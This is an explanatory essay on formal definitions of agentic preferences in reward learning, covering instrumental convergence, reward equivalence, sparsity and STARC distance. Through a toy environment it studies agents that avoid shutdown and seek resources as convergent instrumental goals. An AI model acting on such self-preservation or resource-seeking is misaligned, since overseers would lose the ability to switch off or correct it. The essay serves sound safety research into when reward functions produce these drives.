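# Agentic and non-agentic preferences: formal definitions and whether they predict convergent instrumental goals

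## The question and the concepts it needs

In AI safety research, agentic preferences are informally those that would lead a capable AI system to seek survival, resources and control as means to its other ends, while non-agentic preferences would not. The distinction has no agreed formal definition. In February 2025 Joar Skalse, then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, included it in a list of open problems in the theory of reward learning. Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human data such as demonstrations or comparisons. A reward function assigns numbers to the things a system might bring about, to encode what it should pursue.

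Two of Skalse's proposals concern the distinction, and one is to define it. He suggested, only as an example, that agentic preferences might correspond to sparse reward functions, which are zero on all but a few transitions between states of the world. He also wanted to know what else follows from a definition, such as whether agentic rewards tend to have a large STARC distance, and whether common reward learning methods produce agentic or non-agentic rewards, and under what assumptions. STARC distance measures how differently two reward functions rank courses of action in a given environment, but Skalse didn't specify what an agentic reward should be compared with.

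The companion proposal starts with convergent instrumental goals, which are means, such as staying switched on, that serve many different ends. Many stories of catastrophe from AI rely on such goals, but Skalse wrote that in practice not all reward functions seem to give rise to them. Skalse asked which reward functions do, and whether one that does could be translated into one that does not.

Researchers could answer the question about consequences, by working out exactly which reward functions produce instrumental goals, and still have no definition of "agentic", because those functions might have nothing simple in common. The term "agentic" reflects the hope that they share a short description, which a developer could check a reward function against before giving it to a powerful system. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, the first post in Skalse's series, lists convergent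 instrumental subgoals and Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises it) as possible failure modes when a system maximises a reward function other than the intended one.

### Convergent instrumental goals

The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and its standard example is a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play no chess once someone turns it off. Nobody has to program it to want to survive. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, self-protection, protecting one's own goals from modification, and acquiring resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues similarly that most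 goals require matter, energy and computation, and that more of these resources can usually produce a better outcome.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Achieving certain instrumental goals makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's categories are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked calling these goals "drives". Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with almost any other goal, but people file because they reason that it serves their other goals, and nobody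 has a drive to do it.

The claim covers only "a wide range" of cases, and the same texts attach many conditions to it. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. His strongest case for cognitive enhancement assumes "fairly unbounded" goals and an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence. He also notes that a very high discount rate can make investment in technology pointless. Some goals directly conflict with the usual means. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a system whose utility is the length of time for which its own stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system does best by overwriting its goals, though Omohundro doubts anyone would want to build it.

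Preferences that look modest are not always exceptions. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. If checking uses up nothing it values and no better action is available, it has no reason to stop. Discounting the future does not by itself end an agent's expansion either. It shrinks the present value of resources that a space probe will bring home in a hundred million years, but it shrinks the present value of what the agent gives up to send the probe by the same factor.

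Other exceptions arise from the agent's circumstances rather than its goal, so a definition based only on preferences can't capture them. An agent that arrives late in a universe that rivals have already divided up may find nothing left to acquire, and an agent without the technology to turn raw matter into anything useful may not find it worth collecting. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent with randomly selected desires towards certain choices, including ones that preserve its desires, but such a bias is much weaker than near-universal pursuit.

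### Rewards, returns and policies

Asking which preferences produce instrumental goals requires a model that separates preferences from the environment. The standard choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. When the agent takes action a in state s, the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the reward function R assigns a number, R(s, a, s′), to the transition that occurs. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards don't depend on anything that happened before the agent reached s.

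A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means a more patient agent. A reward ten steps away is multiplied by γ¹⁰, which is about 0.35 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.001 when γ = 0.5. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 2 when γ = 0.5.

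Because transitions can involve chance, we compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. We can compute J(π) by averaging the return over all possible histories. Equivalently, we can multiply each transition's reward by the average number of times the policy makes that transition, discounting later occurrences, and add up the results. J ranks policies from worst to best. "Preferences" here means this ranking, and the reward function is only one way to represent it.

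The model has limits that matter here. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes discounted Markovian rewards as the current default for expressing goals and lists alternatives, such as temporal logic and systems with several objectives. It also notes that the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which economists use to justify numerical utilities, does not show that Markovian rewards can express every reasonable preference. An MDP also contains only one agent, which sees the full state. People who might switch the agent off appear only as part of the transition function. An MDP is therefore enough to study the value of staying on, but not strategic conflict between an AI system and its overseers.

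### Different rewards, same preferences

Many reward functions can produce the same ranking of policies, and a sensible account of preferences should treat them alike. Three kinds of change to a reward function leave this ranking the same.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Every expected return changes by that factor, and the order stays as it was.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state. After discounting, this adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) and subtracts γᵗΦ(sₜ) at step t. The amount added at each step is subtracted at the next, so over a whole history everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. Since a policy can't influence its starting state, every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant.

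S′-redistribution moves reward among the next states that an action might lead to, while keeping the expected reward for taking that action in the current state fixed. For example, if an action flips a fair coin, a reward of 1 for either side averages 1, and so does a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both schemes. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the averages become 1 and 1.8, and the two schemes may rank policies differently.

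So S′-redistribution depends on the environment, whereas scaling and shaping preserve the ranking under any transition function. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has only one possible next state, so S′-redistribution can't change the reward for that transition. But a reward function also assigns rewards to transitions that can never occur, and S′-redistribution can change those to any value.

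For a fixed transition function, two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. *Joar questions*, one mentee's notes on a set of questions from Skalse, credits this result to a 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate. Scaling and shaping are not the only changes that preserve the ranking in every environment at once, as an example from Skalse shows. One reward function gives 1 if a certain action in a certain state leads to one particular next state, a small positive amount ε if it leads to another, and 0 everywhere else. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the ε. Under both, the only way to earn reward is to take that action in that state, sooner and more often, so the ranking is the same whatever the transition probabilities. No combination of scaling and shaping turns one function into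 the other.

### A shutdown example

In a small example environment, the agent begins in a start state with two actions. One leads to a state called "off", where the agent stays permanently. The other leads to a "hub", where the agent picks one of three outcomes, A, B or C, which are also permanent. No chance is involved, so the agent in effect chooses among four futures.

Suppose first that only the permanent states give reward, each at a fixed rate per step. The agent starts receiving reward one step later if it goes through the hub than if it enters "off". It therefore enters the hub exactly when γ times the highest rate among A, B and C exceeds the rate in "off". The table gives returns for three reward functions with γ = 0.9, including one that rewards being in the hub itself.

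| What the reward function pays for | Return from "off" | Best return through the hub | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every step spent in A | 0 | 8.1 | hub |
| 1 for every step spent in "off" | 9 | 0 | off |
| 1 on entering the hub, once | 0 | 1 | hub |

An agent that earns 1 per step in A avoids shutdown, and so would an agent that earned it in B or C. None of them earns anything for being in the hub, but all three go through it to reach different final goals, which makes this a minimal example of instrumental convergence. Theorems about power-seeking use the same asymmetry, that three of the four futures lie on one side of the first choice. The agent that earns its reward in "off" has no reason to enter the hub. The agent in the bottom row avoids shutdown as reliably as the one in the top row, but it does so because it values the hub itself rather than as a way to reach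 another state.

That last contrast, between end and means, cannot be drawn from the individual rewards alone. Take a reward function that gives 1 once, for the move from the hub to A, and nothing else. The hub looks purely instrumental. Now apply potential shaping with Φ equal to 1 at the hub and 0 everywhere else. Entering the hub now gives a reward of γ, moving on to A gives 0, and moving on to B or C gives −1. The returns of the four futures are still γ for A and 0 for the rest, but entering the hub is now the only move with a positive reward, so the hub looks like an end.

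A better test is to change the environment by sealing the hub, so that an agent that enters it stays there, and check whether the agent still prefers it to "off". With the plain reward for reaching A, a sealed hub is worth 0, the same as "off", so the preference disappears. It also disappears with the shaped reward, because the agent gets γ for entering but a penalty of 1 − γ for each further step in the hub, and after discounting these penalties total γ. With the reward for entering the hub, the agent still goes in. In this example, then, avoiding shutdown is instrumental if the avoidance disappears when A, B and C become unreachable.

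This check was devised for the example and is not a published definition. Its weakness is that it uses the reward for staying in the hub, a transition that cannot occur in the original environment. S′-redistribution can set that reward to any value without changing any preference in the original environment, which may change the check's result. Asking what an agent would do in a different environment always involves parts of the reward function that its choices in the current environment do not determine.

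### What a definition has to do

Skalse says little in his published proposals about how to judge a candidate definition, but he went further when supervising people working on the problem. *References*, a page on a former mentee's website, describes their joint work on "Defining Agentic Preferences" at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. *Joar questions*, on the same site, records the questions Skalse set and the mentee's answers. The questions work well as tests for a candidate definition, and the answers show that these tests are easy to fail.

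A reward function could be simply agentic or not, or agentic to some degree. The mentee preferred a scale unbounded in both directions, on which a function could score below zero if it led an agent to waste resources. A scale is useful because it makes it possible to state claims such as "the more agentic the reward, the more the agent would give up to avoid shutdown" and check them against the example.

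The mentee thought it obvious that the answer should not depend on the transition function, because one can always find an environment in which a given reward function produces no agentic behaviour, and that reflects the environment rather than the function. This view has some merit, since developers would like a warning that holds before they know where a system will end up. But if the same reward function leads to shutdown-avoidance in one environment and not in another, then no property of the reward alone can predict the behaviour. An environment-free definition can at best predict what happens across some range of environments, which someone then has to specify.

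Skalse also asked whether an agent that does well by the reward function acts on immediate or long-term concerns, and how far ahead it has to look. A related question is how bad it is if the agent occasionally takes a random action, or if the environment changes at random. In the shutdown example, one slip at the start can be irreversible. An agent that gets 1 per step in A loses its entire 8.1 if it slips into "off". But if the reward in "off" is raised to 0.9 per step, the same slip loses nothing, because "off" is then also worth 8.1. Sensitivity to a single mistake therefore varies a great deal between reward functions, even in the same environment, and could be part of a definition.

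The definition should also fit intuition. To test this, one can check whether it agrees with ordinary judgement in a few simple environments, and look for false positives (rewards that satisfy it but seem non-agentic) or false negatives. Skalse also wanted some explanation of why the definition should be a reasonable formalisation, since a formula could sort a handful of examples correctly by chance.

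Invariance is the sharpest test of a definition of agentic preferences. Scaling and potential shaping never change the ranking of policies, so they should not change whether the preferences count as agentic. If the definition is relative to an environment, it should also be invariant to S′-redistribution, because the redistributed reward encodes the same preferences in that environment. A definition that fails this test depends on how the reward is written.

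The mentee's own definition, which combines curiosity with control over the future, shows that a definition can pass this test merely by ignoring the rewards. According to the notes, S′-redistribution does not affect the definition because curiosity and control depend on the transition function and the agent's beliefs, not on the rewards. That is true of both components, but replacing the reward function with its opposite would not affect them either. Invariance is useful only in a definition that depends on the preferences themselves. The argument also contradicts the mentee's earlier answer that agenticity is independent of the environment.

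Skalse's remaining questions are what fraction of all reward functions are agentic, and what fraction of those that people write by hand for reinforcement learning are. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026), a preprint that shares long passages with the notes, estimates the fraction for random functions. It fixes one ideal agentic function and counts as agentic every function that stays within ε of it at each of n points. If values range from 0 to M, the fraction is roughly (2ε/M)ⁿ. If 2ε/M is 0.01 and n is 10, that is one in 10²⁰. But the same formula holds for the neighbourhood of any function, agentic or not. Kapelko acknowledges this and attributes the tiny number mainly to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The neighbourhood also fails the invariance test, since doubling a reward function can move it outside the neighbourhood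 without changing any preference.

Skalse's list omits the requirement that the definition not be circular, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to state. If "agentic" means "gives rise to convergent instrumental goals", then agentic preferences give rise to such goals by definition, and we learn nothing about any reward function. A useful definition identifies agentic preferences by some other feature, such as sparsity or a long horizon, so it can turn out that preferences with that feature don't give rise to these goals.

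Kapelko's proposal has a version of this problem. Its ideal agentic function is a weighted sum of terms for curiosity, empowerment (how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future state) and further nested objectives. Kapelko matches familiar instrumental goals to these terms, for example resource acquisition to empowerment, and self-preservation to empowerment and curiosity together. But a function that rewards control directly makes control a final goal, so the match is unsurprising and is not evidence about a robot rewarded only for chess. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

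Avoiding circularity also requires defining convergent instrumental goals independently of agentic preferences. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does this for choices between decision trees, the branching sets of options that an action leaves open. A ranking of such trees is a weakly convergent instrumental goal if a randomly generated expected utility maximiser is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the maximiser is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. These definitions are precise and don't refer to agentic preferences. But they apply to a distribution of utility functions, while Skalse asked about individual reward functions. A goal can be strictly convergent even if many reward functions give no reason to pursue it, and those are the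 functions that a definition of "non-agentic" needs to identify.

### Preferences and agency

The word "agentic" can be confusing here because most writing on AI applies it to systems rather than preferences. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as a property of systems built on large language models, with three dimensions: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. None of these depends on what the preferences are about. An agent that prefers to be in the state "off" could score high on all three, and it would switch itself off at the first opportunity.

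The reverse combination is just as possible. Suppose an agent is rewarded for time spent in A but chooses its first move by tossing a coin, so that it ends up in "off" half the time. Its policy shows little sign of agency, even though its reward function is the same one that gave a competent agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The mentee's notes mix the two ideas by citing a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient with no plan and no model of itself. That example concerns how the organism works internally, whereas Skalse had asked whether doing well by a given reward function requires planning, which one can answer without knowing what any actual organism or program does.

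An observer also cannot determine an agent's preference from its behaviour alone. *Introducing Project Telos*, a post about identifying the goals of AI systems, restates the well-known difficulty that behaviour can be rational with respect to many reward functions. The policy of entering the hub and then choosing A is optimal for an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step in A, for one that receives a single reward on arrival, and for one whose reward is zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal. Someone who sees the agent avoid shutdown therefore cannot tell from this alone whether it had any reason to.

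*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, following Gallow, also distinguishes the thesis that power is instrumentally valuable across a relevant set of goals from the stronger thesis that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Skalse's questions concern the first thesis, because they are about what a reward function gives an agent reason to do. Using the answers to predict what a trained system will do requires two more premises: that training has given the system that reward function as its goal, and that the system is competent enough to act on it.

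## Sparse rewards as the definition

Skalse's one concrete suggestion was that agentic preferences might be those that sparse reward functions encode. A chess example helps reconstruct the intuition. If a program rewarded only for checkmate protects its king, it does so because this helps it reach checkmate. A program that receives a small reward for every sensible move has a separate incentive for each one, regardless of where the moves lead. A reward found only at a distant goal therefore seems to force an agent to value the means to that goal, and staying switched on is a means to most goals.

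Ordinary reward functions often blur this contrast. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that these functions tend to combine goals that are ends in themselves with goals that are only means. A task in Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) shows how this can happen. An agent on a line has to pick up a key before it goes to the goal, and the original reward function rewards only reaching the goal. Devidze's method, which designs rewards that are easier to learn from, added a large reward for picking up the key. The key then looks like an end in itself, whereas under the original function only the goal did.

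### Counting non-zero rewards

A definition needs a way to measure sparsity. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that few papers define sparse rewards precisely. Those that do typically set the reward to zero unless the next state lies within a small distance ε of a goal state, which requires a goal and a measure of distance. Devidze's measure is more general and counts the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. One can also count the state-action pairs, called entries here, with non-zero rewards. In one of Devidze's test environments, a grid of 49 cells with four actions, only one of the 196 entries has a non-zero reward.

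Under the candidate definition, a reward function is agentic if the number or share of its non-zero entries is small enough. Both versions depend on how we model the environment. Splitting the goal into a hundred states that differ in some irrelevant detail multiplies the number of non-zero entries by a hundred, and adding empty rooms to a building lowers their share.

Counting exact zeros also makes the definition sensitive to tiny changes in reward. Adding a millionth to some rewards and not to others changes no return by more than a hundred-thousandth when γ = 0.9, but it can turn a sparse function into a dense one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, note that learned reward functions are usually not exactly equivalent to sparse ones because they contain noise. Treating small rewards as zero would help, but the threshold has to be relative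 to the other rewards, or multiplying every reward by a constant could change how many count as zero.

Perhaps for such reasons, Kapelko did not adopt Skalse's suggestion. Kapelko discusses sparsity mainly when arguing about how quickly training might converge on an agentic function, and does not use it in the definition.

### One preference written four ways

The more serious problem is invariance, as a small example shows. A chain has four states, numbered 1 to 4, and two actions. "Advance" moves the agent to the next state, and "stay" leaves it where it is. State 4 ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for advancing from state 3 to state 4. The reward table therefore has six entries, one for each action in states 1 to 3, and only one is non-zero. The example and its arithmetic are not taken from a published source.

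| Entry | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = −3, −2, −1, 0 | Shaped with Φ = 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 | −1 for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance from 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.081 | −1 |
| Advance from 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.09 | −1 |
| Advance from 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Non-zero entries | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

All four reward functions rank every policy in the same order. The potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0 are minus the number of steps left to the end, and shaping with them makes all six entries non-zero. For example, the agent now gets 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 for staying in state 1.

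The potentials 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0 are the best returns the agent can get from each state. Shaping with them leaves no positive rewards, only penalties for staying, and each penalty equals the return lost by wasting one step. Devidze explains that when the potentials are these optimal values, the action that is best in the long run always gives the highest immediate reward too. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore act optimally on the chain, although its preferences haven't changed.

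A reward of −1 for every step is also equivalent. It results from multiplying the original by 9 and shaping with a potential of 10 in states 1 to 3. This is an ordinary way to write a reward function. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests two well-known forms of goal reward: 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, or the same non-zero reward for every transition. On the chain, with a negative step reward, switching from the first form to the second changes the count from one to six but does not change the preferences.

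*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that, in tasks that end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of policies only if the final states have potential zero. All the potentials above meet this condition. The optimal policies stay the same even if the potential keeps changing during training, so the number of non-zero rewards could rise and fall from one training step to the next without changing the agent's task.

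Adding a constant to every reward also removes sparsity. Arumugam and colleagues use this to argue that sparsity can't be what makes a task hard to learn, because the constant leaves the optimal policy and the difficulty unchanged. Their argument holds only if the agent collects the constant for the same number of steps whatever it does. This fails on the chain because the agent stops collecting rewards once it reaches state 4. If the constant is c, staying in state 3 forever is worth 10c and finishing is worth 1 + c, so the agent no longer finishes once c exceeds 1/9.

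In the shutdown example, the agent chooses between "off" and a hub that leads to A, B or C. Rewards can continue indefinitely even after shutdown, because the agent stays in "off" permanently and can still receive rewards there. Suppose every state except "off" gives a reward of 1 per step, so that five of the six states have a reward. Subtracting 1 from the reward in every state lowers every return by the same amount and leaves only a penalty of −1 per step in "off". The bonus for running and the penalty for being switched off therefore express the same preference, but the first looks dense and the second sparse.

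### The sparsest equivalent reward

One repair is to count the non-zero entries in the sparsest reward function that encodes the same preferences. Scaling and shaping can't affect this count, because they don't change which functions encode those preferences. All four versions of the chain reward then score 1. The original and its rescaled copies are the only versions with one non-zero entry.

If the definition is relative to an environment, the search must also cover S′-redistribution. In the earlier coin example, a reward of 1 for either side counts as two non-zero rewards, while the equivalent 2 for heads and 0 for tails counts as one. Counting the average reward for each state and action, instead of the reward for each possible next state, removes this difference.

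Jenner and Gleave built an approximate version of this search to make reward functions easier for people to read. They started with a reward of 1 at a single goal square on a 10×10 grid, then disguised it with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. They also tried a reward that is not sparse, given for following a particular diagonal path to the goal, and the method recovered something similar to it from its shaped versions. The repaired count thus seems to reflect a real difference between preferences, since it is low when only the destination matters and higher when the route matters too. This is close to the intuition behind Skalse's suggestion.

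*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that maximising sparsity is computationally hard in general, but that there are efficient substitutes based on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Jenner and Gleave also used the L1 norm, along with a logarithmic variant, because gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero entries.

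On the chain, this substitute picks the wrong function, because minimising the L1 norm replaces one reward with three penalties. The absolute values add up to 1 in the original but only to 0.081 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.271 in the version shaped with the optimal values, and no other potential makes the sum smaller. The same happens on longer chains, because with n advances the penalties total 1 − γⁿ, which is always less than 1. On a grid, many squares offer several wrong moves each, so the penalties can add up to more than the goal reward, which may be why the method worked there. Penalising non-zero rewards in this way affects both which preference a method learns and which reward function represents it.

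### Sparsity after canonicalisation

Another way to avoid the search is to convert every reward function to a standard form and count its non-zero entries. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines such conversions, called canonicalisation functions. Each one is linear, changes a reward function only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and gives two reward functions the same form exactly when they differ only in those ways.

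Their simplest example starts by choosing any policy π. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s for an agent that follows π. The standard form of a reward function R is then

c(R)(s, a) = the average over next states s′ of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

This is shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over the next states. The result measures how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

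The number of non-zero entries is now invariant, but it depends on π. On the chain, if π always stays, V is zero everywhere and the standard form is the original reward, which has one non-zero entry. If π always advances, V equals the optimal values and the standard form has three non-zero entries. If π picks each action half the time, all six entries are non-zero, at about ±0.061 in state 1, ±0.074 in state 2 and ±0.091 in state 3.

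The preferences give no reason to choose one of these policies over another. Skalse and colleagues used the uniformly random policy in their experiments, but it is a poor basis for counting zeros. With two actions, a state's entries are zero under that policy only if both actions are equally good when the agent acts at random afterwards. The count then measures how many states contain a choice that matters, which in most tasks is nearly all of them.

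Skalse and colleagues also define a minimal standard form, the equivalent reward function with the smallest norm. This form exists and is unique for the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and its weighted versions, so it doesn't require an arbitrary choice of π. But minimising the L2 norm tends to produce many small entries rather than a few large ones. On the chain, with the potential of state 4 held at zero, the minimal form has six non-zero entries, the smallest about 0.008. These standard forms work for comparing reward functions, which is their purpose, but their zeros have no special meaning.

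### Information sparsity

Arumugam and colleagues propose measuring something other than zeros. In their view, a task is hard to learn when the agent's early actions have little to do with the returns it gets. They consider the distribution of the return Z after taking action a in state s, and compare it with the distribution in s before the action is known. The average difference over the states and actions that a policy visits is the mutual information between action and return:

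I(A; Z | S) = average of D(p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. An MDP is ε-information-sparse if this quantity is at most ε for every policy the agent might start learning with. A large grid with one distant goal is a typical case, because an agent that moves at random gets a return of zero almost whatever it does.

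Information sparsity passes part of the invariance test. Scaling and potential shaping change all the returns from a given state in the same way, so neither makes it easier or harder to guess the action from the return. Arumugam and colleagues list reward shaping among the remedies for information sparsity, but the bonus in their example is the negated distance to the goal. Adding that bonus at every step is not potential shaping and can change the preferences.

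S′-redistribution affects the measure. Suppose an agent chooses at random between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and an action that flips a fair coin. If heads and tails both give 1, the return is always 1 and carries no information about the choice. If heads gives 2 and tails gives 0, the return reveals which action the agent took, which is one bit of information. The agent is indifferent between the two actions in both cases.

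The definition also depends on the learner. If the agent starts with a single policy that never randomises, the information is zero for every reward function, because the state already determines the action. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that giving an agent a set of ready-made skills can remove information sparsity by changing the policies it starts with. Depending on the learner makes sense for a measure of how hard learning is, but Skalse asks what a reward function gives an agent reason to do, and the answer should not change when the agent acquires a new skill.

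The three repairs also share a weakness, which is that they give a reward function R and its opposite, −R, the same score even though the two encode opposite preferences. Reversing the sign of a reward leaves zeros as zeros, so the sparsest equivalent of −R has as many non-zero entries as that of R. Canonicalisation is linear, so the standard form of −R is the standard form of R with the signs reversed. Someone who can guess the action from a return can guess it equally well from the negative of that return. According to *Joar questions*, Skalse suggested that a definition relative to an environment should perhaps be invariant only to scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution. Such a definition should detect a reversal of sign.

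### Positive rewards and penalties in the shutdown example

The shutdown example makes it possible to check whether sparse rewards really lead agents to avoid shutdown more often than dense ones. The figures below are arithmetic on that example, not published results. Each state pays a fixed reward per step, and the start state doesn't matter, because the agent always leaves it after one step. Let r be the reward in "off", h the reward in the hub and M the highest of the rewards in A, B and C. Comparing the two returns and cancelling common factors, the agent enters the hub when

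r < (1 − γ)h + γM.

First, suppose a single reward of +1 is placed at random on "off", the hub, A, B or C, and the others have zero reward. If it lands on "off", the agent switches off. In the other four cases, the agent stays on for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

In a dense case for comparison, all five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The right-hand side of the inequality then lies between 0 and 1, so the probability that r falls below it equals that side's value. On average, h is 1/2 and M, the highest of three rewards, is 3/4. The agent therefore stays on with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9.

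The final case is a single penalty of −1 placed at random. If it lands on "off", the agent stays on. If it lands on the hub, the agent switches off to avoid passing through it. If it lands on A, B or C, the agent can choose one of the other two, so "off" and the hub are equally good.

| Reward function | Stays on | Switches off | Indifferent | Stays on only as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of +1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
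| Uniform rewards, γ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Uniform rewards, γ = 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.27 |
| One penalty of −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column uses the sealed-hub check, which counts shutdown-avoidance as instrumental if it disappears once A, B and C are out of reach. The check assumes that a sealed hub still gives a reward of h per step. With a single +1, three of the four agents that stay on do so to reach A, B or C, and the fourth does so because its reward is in the hub. With uniform rewards, avoidance is purely instrumental when r lies between h and h + γ(M − h), which has probability 0.3γ. Many of the other agents that stay on would enter even a sealed hub, because it gives them more reward than "off". With a single penalty, the only agent that strictly prefers to stay on is the one whose penalty is on "off".

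Sparse positive rewards therefore do better on this test than their failure at invariance might suggest. The effect of sparsity is easier to see when only the four permanent states have rewards. A single +1 placed at random among them favours staying on with probability 3/4, whatever the discount factor. Independent uniform rewards do so with probability 3γ/4, which is 0.375 at γ = 0.5 and 0.675 at γ = 0.9, because an impatient agent may accept a modest reward in "off" rather than wait a step for a larger one. Sparsity removes the competing rewards, so even an impatient agent will wait if the +1 is in another state. This effect shrinks as the agent becomes more patient.

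The figure of three in four comes from the environment, where three of the four permanent states are behind the hub. If "off" led to a choice of three outcomes and the hub to only one, the same random +1 would usually favour "off".

An agent with a single positive reward at A has to stay on to reach it, but an agent with a single penalty at A can avoid it just as well in "off". Anyone who samples sparse rewards for a simulation therefore has to choose their sign, and that choice alone can determine whether shutdown-avoidance appears.

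A better version of Skalse's suggestion might count good futures instead of non-zero rewards. In the shutdown example, a reward of 1 per step in A makes one of the four futures better than the rest, and a penalty of 1 per step in A makes that future worse than the rest. Scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution preserve this difference, while reversing the sign does not. But a reward of 1 per step in "off" also makes exactly one future better than the rest, and an agent with this reward switches itself off at once.

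## Distance between reward functions as the definition

The three repairs of the sparsity definition gave every reward function the same score as its negative. A distance between reward functions avoids this, because a reward function is far from its own negative. Skalse suggested that agentic rewards, once defined, might tend to have a large STARC distance. Kapelko's March 2026 preprint uses distance as the definition itself, so that a reward function is more agentic the closer it is to an ideal one.

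### How STARC works

Skalse and colleagues show that the size of the entry-by-entry difference between two reward functions does not reliably measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a million puts it far from the original by this measure but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. If a reward function's values are tiny, it is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

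STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", avoids both errors. It begins by replacing each reward function R with a standard form c(R), using one of the canonicalisation functions described earlier, so that potential shaping and S′-redistribution no longer make a difference. It then divides the standard form by its size, which cancels positive scaling:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

Here n is a norm, a measure of size that is zero only for the zero vector. If every policy has the same expected return, the reward function is "trivial" and its standard form is zero. Nothing can be divided by zero, so STARC leaves trivial rewards where they are. The last step measures how far apart the two results lie:

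d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

The metric m can be the norm of the difference, or any metric within constant factors of it. STARC is therefore a family of distances that differ in their choice of c, n and m. In all of them, two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

Geometrically, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted numbers of times it makes each transition. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the best policy is the one whose point is furthest in that direction. STARC distance is, up to constant factors, the angle between two such directions after removing any part perpendicular to the solid, which doesn't affect how policies are ranked.

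STARC had two predecessors. EPIC, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes potential shaping without relying on a particular environment, then measures how strongly the two rewards correlate. DARD, from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), does the same but uses the environment's transition function.

### What the distance guarantees

Suppose R₁ is the true objective, but someone chooses between policies by looking at R₂. Regret is the return, measured by R₁, that this person loses. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound on it. If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), so that R₂ gives no reason to object to a switch from π₁ to π₂, then

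J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

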